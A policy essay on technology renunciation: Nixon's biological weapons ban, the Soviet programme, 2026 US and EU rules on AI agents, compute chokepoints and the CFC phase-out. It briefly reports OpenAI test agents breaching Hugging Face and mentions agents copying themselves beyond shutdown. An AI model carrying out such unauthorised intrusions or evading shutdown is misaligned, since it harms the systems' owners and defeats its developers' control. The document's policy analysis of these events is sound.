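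Nixon announced his decision on 25 November, saying that mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". The formal order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), renounced every form of biological warfare, including weapons meant only to incapacitate. It required Laird to recommend how to dispose of the stocks and committed the government to the principles of a British draft treaty. Defensive research could continue, as could any offensive research needed to work out what defences the country required.

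The same order restricted chemical weapons much less. The United States promised not to use them first but kept them for retaliation, and the promise did not cover tear gas or herbicides.

Toxins are poisons that living things produce, but chemists can also make some of them, so officials still disagreed about whether Nixon had renounced them. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep all toxins, the State Department wanted to give them all up, and Kissinger proposed banning only those made biologically. Meselson sent Kissinger a paper with a section on the president's credibility, which included a question from a Washington Post editorial: how could Nixon give up one kind of poison and accept another?

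In February 1970 Nixon renounced all toxins, however they were made. By Meselson's account, Kissinger told him that only the section on credibility had mattered to the president, and that nobody cared much about toxins. Wampler notes that even the Joint Chiefs thought only one toxin in the arsenal deserved further research, so Nixon could protect his credibility while giving up almost nothing of military value.

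The Army then destroyed its stocks, and the Defense Department gave up the Arkansas factory and the biological laboratories at Fort Detrick. But the CIA secretly kept a small collection of agents and toxins, which a Senate investigation revealed in 1975.

### Which reasons counted most

Arms control scholar Jonathan Tucker's detailed history of the decision, *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), describes several motives. The declassified papers make it possible to judge how much each one mattered.

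Public pressure explains why the review happened in 1969, but it explains the result poorly. People were angry about dead sheep, nerve gas and herbicides, all of which involved chemical weapons, and Nixon kept those. He gave up biological weapons, which his advisers valued least. The decision was popular, and the day after the announcement he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Johnson could not have managed it.

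The doubts about military usefulness are the best documented. Officials expressed them to each other in secret, when they had no need to impress the public. They accepted that the weapons could kill people over large areas, as American and British trials had shown, but doubted that they would add anything to a nuclear arsenal that could already do the same more predictably.

There is less evidence that fear of cheap weapons spreading influenced Nixon. In *Biological warfare*, a book review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Tucker finds it plausible that American planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb" and that Nixon wanted to persuade other countries that biological weapons weren't worth the effort. The staff summary mentions that the weapons were cheap and that almost any industrial nation could make them, but it does not use this as an argument for any of the options. Meselson did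 believe the argument, though, and put it to people close to the president.

Timing also helped. The New York Times (1994), which attributed the restraint to national interest rather than philanthropy, noted that Nixon acted a few years before scientists invented genetic engineering. If he had waited, the Joint Chiefs might have had a more promising weapon to defend.

### A treaty without inspectors

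The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, though they may keep agents for peaceful or protective purposes. The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself.

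Soviet leaders signed the treaty and then expanded their programme. In about 1973 they set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected to the United States in 1992, estimated that it employed more than 30,000 people at its peak, several times as many as Fort Detrick in 1945. He had been the first director of a plant at Stepnogorsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. Meselson reports that the plant made dozens of trial runs so that it could start full production if Moscow ordered it, but that the order never came.

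An accident exposed part of the programme. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials publicly raised the possibility of a treaty violation in March 1980, after reports appeared in the Russian émigré press, but they couldn't prove one. Meselson thought for years that the meat explanation was plausible.

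The truth came out because people inside the system talked and the Soviet Union collapsed. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the network. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. That summer Meselson took a team to the city. Statecraft's *How to catch a lab leak* describes him mapping the victims' graves with Russian investigators. The team's 1994 paper showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

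Yeltsin promised to end the programme, and Russia agreed in principle to let American and British experts visit its military laboratories in return for visits to theirs. The arrangement broke down later in the 1990s, leaving several of the main military sites closed to foreigners. Since 2021 the State Department has assessed that Russia still has an offensive programme.

Supporters of the convention have to explain why it is worth having when the Soviet Union ignored it for twenty years. Meselson's answer, which he heard from a former Soviet arms negotiator, is that governments usually decide in committee whether to violate a treaty, and even without inspections, someone from the foreign ministry may ask what happens if the other side finds out. A leader caught lying to another leader loses the ability to negotiate. This concern may well have restrained some governments, but it did not restrain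 the Soviet Union, which had the most to hide.

### Why the United States did not restart

Soviet cheating is the obvious argument against one country giving up a technology alone. American restraint did not lead to Soviet restraint, partly because some Soviet officials did not believe the Americans had really stopped. Alibek thought Nixon's renunciation was a hoax. The secret CIA collection and the permitted defensive research made such suspicions easier to hold.

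When the United States learned about the Soviet programme, it did not build new biological weapons. The Reagan administration spent more on defensive research instead. American officials had decided in 1969 that retaliating with biological weapons would achieve little, and the size of the Soviet programme gave them no reason to change their minds. The country still had nuclear missiles to deter an attack.

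A little algebra shows when a state can afford to give something up without trusting its rival. Let g be what a programme is worth if the rival keeps its promise, h what it is worth if the rival cheats, and p the chance of cheating. If the programme costs 10 in money and political damage, the state keeps it when

(1 − p) × g + p × h > 10

Suppose that for biological weapons g was 2 and h was 4. The programme would be worth only 4 even if the rival was certain to cheat, so the state would give it up without needing inspectors. Now suppose that another technology is worth 6 if the rival holds back and 40 if the rival goes ahead. The state keeps it as soon as the chance of cheating exceeds about 12%, so only very good verification could reassure it.

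The Soviet Union also gained very little from cheating. It never used the weapons in a war with the West, and the known victims of Sverdlovsk were its own citizens. A state that secretly kept using AI agents could benefit without a war, because the agents could write software or find weaknesses in other countries' computers every day.

In 2001 journalists revealed three secret American projects meant as a hedge against cheating on the convention. One had partly recreated a Soviet biological bomblet. Officials described the work as defensive, but some people inside the government worried that it might violate the convention. A country that studies a rival's weapons to defend itself can look much like one preparing to use them.

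### Verification talks in 2025 and 2026

Members of the convention spent much of the 1990s negotiating an inspection system. In July 2001 the George W. Bush administration rejected the draft, arguing that it would not reliably detect cheating and could expose defensive research and commercial secrets. Meselson blames the drug industry's American trade association for much of the resistance. The head of the drug company Merck told him that the company would welcome inspections, but by then the United States had pulled out of the negotiations.

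Governments set up a new working group in 2022 and hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, but it did not. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system.

The group met again in August 2026. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports progress on a proposed body to follow scientific developments, but says disputes continue over controls on the transfer of materials and technology. The group still had to make recommendations on seven subjects, including compliance and verification, and had five days of negotiation left before a review conference in 2027.

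Those days began on 7 December. In a video message to the group, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that AI was making biological weapons easier to obtain and that the convention still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

### Which of the reasons apply to AI agents

The most important reason for renouncing biological weapons in 1969 was that nuclear weapons made them redundant. A state considering limits on AI agents would lack a comparable reason, because no existing system outperforms agents at what they do. A government without agents would have to rely on people and non-agentic systems, and would probably fall behind a rival that used all three.

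Doubts about the reliability of biological weapons apply only partly to AI agents. Commanders distrust any weapon whose effects they cannot predict, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for refusing to let its models run fully autonomous weapons. But developers can test an agent millions of times and improve it within months, whereas the military could not freely test lethal diseases on people. Unreliability is therefore a reason to delay deploying agents, but developers may eventually fix it.

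The economic difference is just as large. In 1970 the Pentagon spent about $20 million a year on biological research, and it planned to keep half of that for defence. No company had customers for the weapons. Drug manufacturers had no reason to oppose the ban, but their trade association still helped to defeat inspections. AI companies would have reason to fight both a ban on agents and the inspections to enforce it. Governments would still insist on verification, perhaps by tracking computing chips, because h would be high enough to require it.

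Meselson's argument about cheap weapons applies best to AI agents, though only to some kinds. A state with skilled human hackers and many valuable computers to protect might prefer that nobody had agents that could break into systems on their own. Developing such agents would show poorer states and criminals what was possible and perhaps give them something to copy. The state could renounce those agents and still allow the ones that handle invoices or write code.

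Such a promise would be harder to define than Nixon's. He allowed offensive research when it was needed for defence, and with biological weapons the line between research and stockpiling was at least fairly clear. An agent that searches a company's software for flaws so that engineers can fix them takes most of the same steps as one that searches in order to break in. An exception for defence could therefore let a government keep nearly everything it had promised to give up.

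## Government rules on AI agents: bans, licences and duties

A law can ban AI systems from acting on their own, require a licence for it, or allow it but impose duties such as supervision and record-keeping. As of December 2026, the main AI laws in force in the European Union and the United States mostly impose duties. American lawmakers have proposed bans and licences, but their bills generally target dangerous abilities rather than whether a person approves what the system does. Even so, the US government can take a powerful model off the market quickly, as it did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

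### A ban on superintelligence and its precursors

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An agent that processes invoices falls far short of both definitions.

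The bill would also ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe the traits below.

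| Precursor trait | Could a system that only gives advice have it? |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly speeding up AI research | It could speed up research but not automate it |
| Getting around restrictions to hack into computers | Only if a person carried out its instructions |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Yes |
| Deceiving people | Yes |
| Modifying its own functions | No |

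The list does not separate agents from other AI. The ban would cover a chatbot that could help design a nerve gas, but not an agent that paid bills and whose model had none of the listed traits. Developers use the same general-purpose models for chatbots and agents, so the ban could also remove many of today's agents.

Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, argues that it would outlaw what the leading laboratories are building now. The sponsors' own press release describes today's models as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI". A court might have to decide how much acceleration counts as "greatly", but the bill does not qualify the word "automate". Reason also objects that people could face criminal penalties for reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Casar responds to the charge of overreach by saying that the bill would not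 pause all AI systems.

For advanced AI that is not superintelligent, the bill would impose a moratorium and then require a licence. According to Stan, companies would have to stop work on systems whose training takes 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A company would then have to get a charter from the department, submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release. This is close to how the United States licenses nuclear reactors, and a slow department could raise costs in the same way.

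Under *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. In their summary, Sanders and Casar compare this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what they call a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the firm.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Sanders's bill, but that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would only ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, and he thought some Republicans might support it. Casar's bill would forbid one use of agents, inside a handful of companies, and would not restrict the agents that customers buy.

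### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an export control directive, and Anthropic took its two most powerful models offline. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, writes that the government had concluded the models' safeguards were too weak to prevent catastrophic cybersecurity incidents. The models were back online on 1 July, after 19 days.

Export controls normally restrict goods and technology that leave the country or pass to foreign nationals. They can take effect quickly because the US Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule. It used this power in April 2025 to stop Nvidia selling its H20 chip to China, but three months later Nvidia announced that the government would grant the licences.

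Anthropic's models were also easy to withdraw because they ran on computers the company controlled, so it could stop serving them. No order could have recalled a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

The government had no AI licensing law to apply. An executive order issued the same month called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly imposed no licensing requirement. But OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

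Lieu complains that Washington "had to improvise with a blunt trade instrument" that had no risk thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. He was promoting his own bill, but the lack of thresholds is a weakness, because a developer who doesn't know which property of a model will bring an order can't design a product to avoid one. The concern in June was hacking, and the order cut off both people who only asked the models questions and people who ran them as agents. It gave Anthropic a reason to strengthen its safeguards and keep in touch with officials, but no particular reason to build less autonomous systems.

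The cost was also limited. Nineteen days is about 5% of a year, so if sales were steady and customers came back, Anthropic lost about 5% of a year's income from the two models. That raises C_A, the developer's cost of taking the agentic path, much less than a lasting ban would. A company might change its plans if it expected frequent orders like this, or one that lasted for years. The June episode is good evidence that a government can act within days, but not that it would keep an order in place for long when customers rely on the model.

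### Evaluation before release and a switch to turn models off

A year earlier, in September 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to put their most advanced systems through a federal evaluation programme before deploying them, and would fine those that refused at least $1 million a day. The bill is unusual in explicitly covering systems that can operate on their own for long periods. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists one cosponsor from each party. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day Hawley introduced it and was still there in June 2026.

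Lieu's own bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would allow autonomous systems to operate until something went wrong. He introduced it on 23 July 2026 with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reports a maximum penalty of $20 million per violation.

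The draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed that it had been breached, so the breach can't have been the reason for writing the bill. The two congressmen announced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had carried out the breach. Newspapers reported the bill as a response, and the breach brought it attention.

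Officials could use the power in a "loss-of-control scenario", which Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, describes as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. The Hugging Face breach would fit this definition. Deliberately selling an agent for a dangerous job might not, because the developer would have intended the action. Since the definition depends on whether control failed, a fully autonomous agent that did what its developer wanted would be lawful.

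Most companies could comply cheaply, since a developer that runs a model on its own servers can already turn it off. Stopping an agent that has copied itself or started other programs elsewhere is a harder engineering problem. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026) reports that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass the bill in the session after the November elections. If the bill has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

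### Duties on agents that people already use

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It has no separate category for agents, but its definition of an AI system covers software with "varying levels of autonomy", which includes both chatbots and agents. A company's duties depend mainly on what people use the system for. For high-risk uses, such as hiring or deciding who gets a loan, the developer must design the system so that a person can oversee, override and stop it. The business using the system must keep its logs for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee it.

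The Act does not make those people approve each action, except when a system identifies someone from a distance by their face or another physical trait. Two people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

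Developers of the largest models have had separate duties since August 2025. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, the same figure Sanders and Casar chose. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also add smaller models to this group, and may consider factors such as how autonomous a model is and which tools it can use. Developers can still sell models in this group as agents.

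California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face breach would not have qualified on that ground. China's 2023 measures on generative AI, which predate most agents, require companies to pass a security assessment before offering the public a service that could influence opinion.

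Other proposals also accept that agents will be in use. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler have proposed a bill on the security of agents, and Senator Mark Warner has proposed a registry and a duty of loyalty. A person with a duty of loyalty, such as a trustee, must put the interests of the person they serve ahead of their own. For an AI agent that books travel, that could mean not choosing a hotel because it pays the agent's developer the highest commission. Users would have more reason to trust such an agent and might let it do more alone, so the duty could increase agents' autonomy. In Britain, four regulators set out their position in a letter in November 2026, but regulators can't create a new offence by letter and can only explain or enforce existing law.

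| Rule | What it does to autonomy | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Forbids the most capable systems; pauses and then licenses other advanced AI | Bill |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Requires federal evaluation before deployment | Bill |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Leaves it in place, with shutdown in an emergency | Bill; its sponsor wants a vote before January |
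| Gottheimer-Lawler bill | Leaves it in place, with rules on security | Proposed |
| Warner's registry and duty of loyalty | Leaves it in place, with duties | Proposed |
| EU AI Act | Mostly leaves it in place, with supervision and testing | In force, with some duties starting later |
| California's frontier AI law | Leaves it in place, with reporting | In force |
| China's generative AI measures | Require an assessment before some public services open | In force |
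| Letter of four British regulators | Leaves it in place under existing law | Sent in November |

### A definition that a court can apply

Phrases such as "many steps" and "little or no human approval" are too vague to define an agent in law, though they work in conversation. A defendant's lawyer would ask how many steps count as many, and whether a person who clicks "allow all" in the morning has approved everything the agent does that day. Approval can also be a formality, since a clerk who approves 600 payments an hour has six seconds for each.

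Legislators have avoided some of these questions by specifying which decisions a human must make. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since 2025, health insurers may use AI to review requests for treatment, but only a doctor or other qualified professional may refuse one on medical grounds. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have applied a similar rule to employers who discipline or dismiss workers.

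EU data protection law has a broader rule, which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. The German credit agency Schufa argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the score itself counted as the decision if the bank drew strongly on it. The court looked at who really decided, which is also the right test when a clerk has only six seconds to decide. But Schufa's software only gave advice, so a rule against autonomous decisions can also cover non-agentic systems when people defer to them.

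The most workable definition for AI agents would probably be a list of actions, such as paying more than a set amount, dismissing an employee or deleting a company's records. For each action, the law would specify who must approve it and what that person must see first. An agent could do anything not on the list without approval. Developers would look for ways around the list, perhaps by splitting one large payment into several small ones, and legislators would have to keep adding to it.

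### Agents inside the developer's own walls

Most AI law would not have covered the models that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI was only testing them. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, and the Chinese measures apply to services offered to the public.

Internal use matters more as developers rely on agents to build the next models. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. A rule that stopped companies from selling agents would not restrict this use, and might encourage it, because the computers that had served customers would be free for research.

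Some American measures do cover developers' internal use of AI. The Sanders-Casar bill would prohibit both internal and external deployment of any system with a precursor trait. California already requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, describes a more targeted proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would track how capable the leading systems are becoming at doing AI research on their own. It points out that the public does not always see the most advanced systems.

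To enforce such a rule, officials need information from inside the organisations it covers. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests legal protection for employees who report violations, outside audits, and resident inspectors like those the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at reactors. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to advanced AI, but the essay mostly recommends ways to keep a halt possible.

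### Computing chips as the chokepoint

Chips are the best candidate for a chokepoint in AI because very few factories can make the most advanced ones. Those factories depend on a few suppliers of special memory and of the machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Most of the world's AI computing power also sits in a small number of large data centres. These are visible enough for a law to target, and a bill Sanders introduced in March (U.S. Senate, 2026) would stop the construction of new ones until Congress had passed AI safeguards.

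Barnett describes a more selective system. Governments would ban training runs that use more than a set number of operations, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, and let other countries check all of this.

The limit can work because anyone who knows how many chips a company has can estimate how much training it could do:

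training operations = chips × operations per second × share of time in use × seconds

If a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and is busy 40% of the time, 10,000 such chips would perform 10^25 operations in about 29 days. An inspector could estimate that from the building's size and electricity use, without reading any code.

This chokepoint may not last. Smugglers already move chips to places where nobody records them, and companies are learning to train one model across several smaller sites. Better methods also reduce the computing that a given level of ability requires. Barnett cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If the factor is g, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would fit on 10 chips after

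ln(1,000) / ln(g) years

which is about 6.3 years when g is 3 and 1.7 years when g is 60. The range is so wide that a government can't know how long it has. Barnett thinks governments may recognise the point of no return only after passing it, and therefore recommends acting early, for example by requiring new chips to report their location.

Training a model is also much easier to control than running one. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The files of the best downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. A company might promise to delete a dangerous model, but nobody has found a way to prove that no copies remain.

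A more basic limitation for a rule about agents is that chips can reveal roughly how much training took place, but not whether it produced an agent. Developers usually make a model better at acting through a later stage of training, in which it practises tasks, and the chips perform the same kinds of calculation then as in any other stage. Much of the autonomy then comes from ordinary software that passes the model's commands to other programs and prompts it for the next step. That software needs no special chips, and the same model can both answer a student's question and run a company's servers.

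Monitoring what the chips run would help only a little. Barnett discusses ways to confirm that a data centre runs only approved models, but an approved model could still be used in an agent. Barnett's plan would let people keep using existing systems, because they are not catastrophically dangerous. It could stop developers training more powerful models while today's agents kept working.

A government that objected to autonomy in particular would need a chokepoint where agents act, not where developers train them. Banks already control one, since an agent can't move money without access to an account, and American banks have begun to limit that access. The companies that run email, online shops and cloud computing control others. These firms can detect software logging in, at least if it identifies itself, and regulators know how to fine them. But an agent that only writes code or analyses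 documents on its owner's computer uses none of these services.

### The argument that restraint helps China

President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". If that is right, a country that restrains its companies gives up a decisive advantage. Barnett, who wants restraint, accepts part of this argument, writing that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals, and that almost any lasting restraint requires countries to verify one another's compliance.

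A country with a large lead could also pause briefly and stay ahead. If the United States were 12 months ahead and paused for six, it would still be six months ahead, provided that China did not speed up. This argument applies less well to the Sanders-Casar pause, which has no fixed end date and could outlast any lead if the new department were slow to hire.

Others would rather negotiate. Chinese President Xi Jinping was on a state visit to Washington the week Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, and Roll Call reports that Sanders urged Trump to work with Xi on limits, including a ban on superintelligence. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wanted an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which did not endorse the ban, had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal.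 Trump told the UN that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

Some in the technology industry object to a mandatory American pause without such a deal. Casar replied that no other industry sets safety limits according to its own tolerance for risk. That is a fair argument for having rules, but it doesn't answer the objection, because in most other industries looser rules can't give a foreign competitor a military advantage.

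Negotiators have a precedent in the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear forces despite deep mutual distrust. Inspectors could count chips much as they counted missiles. An agreement against autonomous agents would be much harder to inspect, because a government could run them on computers it was allowed to own and call the agents chatbots.

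The objection is weaker against rules on how people use agents within a country. If an American bank has to get a person's approval before an agent makes a large payment, the bank loses some time, but no laboratory has to stop training models. China already makes its own companies pass an assessment before they open some AI services to the public. A strict approval rule could still slow American research indirectly, by reducing the sales that help fund it. The size of the slowdown would depend on whether customers would pay nearly as much for an agent that needed approval to act.

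## What the technology was redirected to: the need for a substitute

People give up a technology more easily when something else does most of the same job. The best-documented example is the replacement of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that once cooled most refrigerators. The largest CFC manufacturer resisted limits for more than a decade, then supported them once it expected to sell the replacements. Researchers have proposed AI systems that might replace agents. The most developed proposal has not led to a finished product, and the organisation behind it plans to use it first to supervise agents.

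### CFCs and the ozone layer

General Motors' laboratories discovered CFCs in the 1920s. CFCs were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable, and manufacturers later used them in aerosol sprays and insulating foam and to clean electronics. By the mid-1970s the American company DuPont had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. The chemicals hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. The chlorine (Cl) then reacts with ozone (O₃):

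Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so a single atom can destroy a large number of ozone molecules.

Spray cans were the first products to move away from CFCs. In 1975 the consumer products company Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols, and other large companies followed. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, find that the market moved faster than the politicians, putting as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Companies could switch quickly because other gases and hand pumps worked nearly as well in a spray can. Nobody had an equally good replacement for the CFCs in refrigerators, and manufacturers went on using them there for well over a decade.

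### DuPont before and after it had a substitute in sight

DuPont spent about $70 million on research into replacements in the late 1970s, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005). Its chemists identified several, but all were too toxic or too expensive. The National Academy of Sciences then lowered its estimate of future ozone loss from 16% to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. With less pressure to find a substitute, DuPont stopped funding the research. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

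In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. The following year two DuPont scientists calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tested. That September the company announced that it would support an international limit on production.

DuPont also had a financial reason. The loss of the American aerosol market had left manufacturers with too much capacity, and the price of CFCs had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. The company expected replacements to sell for 5 to 10 times as much, and few competitors could make them. But customers would pay that price only if they could no longer buy CFCs. A limit would therefore lower V_A, the value to the developer of continuing with CFCs, and raise V_B, the value of the alternative.

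Most users could afford a substitute for CFCs. If a $600 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price would add $18, or 3%, to the price of the refrigerator. Maxwell and Briscoe note that customers worried more about having to scrap equipment they already owned.

DuPont said it had simply followed the science. Its scientists' calculations support this, but the company had also abandoned its research when regulation seemed unlikely and revived it when regulation seemed likely. A Greenpeace report, *Du Pont*, accuses it of campaigning against effective controls even after governments had signed a treaty, and cites a letter Heckert sent to senators on 4 March 1988. Later that month a scientific panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont promised to stop making CFCs altogether.

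The expectation of a substitute was enough to change the company's position, even though it still had no replacement ready for its main customers. Company officials told the Los Angeles Times that alternatives for key uses, chiefly refrigeration, were at least five years away (*Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*).

### The timetable and the trade rules

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and tightened it as the evidence and the replacements improved.

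| Decision | Limit on CFCs in industrial countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze at 1986 levels, a 20% cut by mid-1994 and a further 30% by mid-1999 |
| London, 1990 | Complete phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Complete phase-out by 1996 |

Developing countries had more time, and from 1990 a fund paid for by richer countries helped them to switch.

A company might still have moved its factory to a country outside the treaty and shipped CFCs back. UNEP's *Article 4*, the treaty's section on trade, blocked this by requiring members to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members. Members also had to list products containing CFCs and then stop importing those products from non-members, unless they had formally objected to the list. Brack explains that a non-member could avoid the restrictions if it met the same limits and supplied data to prove it. The rules therefore removed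 much of the advantage of staying out of the treaty.

CFC producers raced to develop substitutes while sharing the cost of safety tests. They also profited from the shortage of CFCs. The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* reports a government projection that the treaty would bring the five American producers about $7 billion. In 1990 Congress taxed some of these profits.

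The threat of a ban encouraged CFC users to look for substitutes that no chemical company was selling. Electronics companies began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, or changed their methods so that the boards needed no cleaning. As a result, DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

### What the treaty achieved

The Montreal Protocol has halted 99% of world production of the chemicals it covers, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly than production fell, because CFCs remain in the air for decades. A 2022 international assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by 2040 across most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived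 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

Weather affects the size of the ozone hole, so any single year is a poor guide to its recovery. The 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica. The 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had been the same as in 2000.

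Some of the early replacements still damaged ozone, so governments later restricted them too. Other replacements contained no chlorine but were powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those as well.

The treaty also exempted ozone-depleting chemicals that factories turn into other products, because negotiators expected their use to decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study that found this use instead grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. The resulting leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years.

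### Substitutes in the four standard cases

Airlines bought wide-bodied subsonic jets such as the Boeing 747, which were slower than supersonic airliners but much cheaper to run. Electricity companies that did not order reactors burned coal and gas. Most couples who might have wanted embryo editing could use embryo screening instead. The United States kept its nuclear and conventional arms when it gave up biological weapons.

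These cases can't prove that a halt needs a substitute, since people usually cite them because the technology did stop. Differences within the Montreal Protocol are better evidence, because the same governments were enforcing the same treaty, and they gave users more time where there was nothing as good to switch to. Spray cans stopped using CFCs quickly, but new asthma inhalers needed years of medical testing, and American pharmacies sold the most common kind with CFCs until the end of 2008. California strawberry growers won exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, for about a decade after the 2005 deadline because the alternatives worked less well.

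### A predictor without goals of its own

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described a possible substitute for AI agents in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would build theories about the world from data and use them to answer questions, without pursuing a goal. People could use it to do research, check agents' proposed actions, or work out how to build more capable AI safely.

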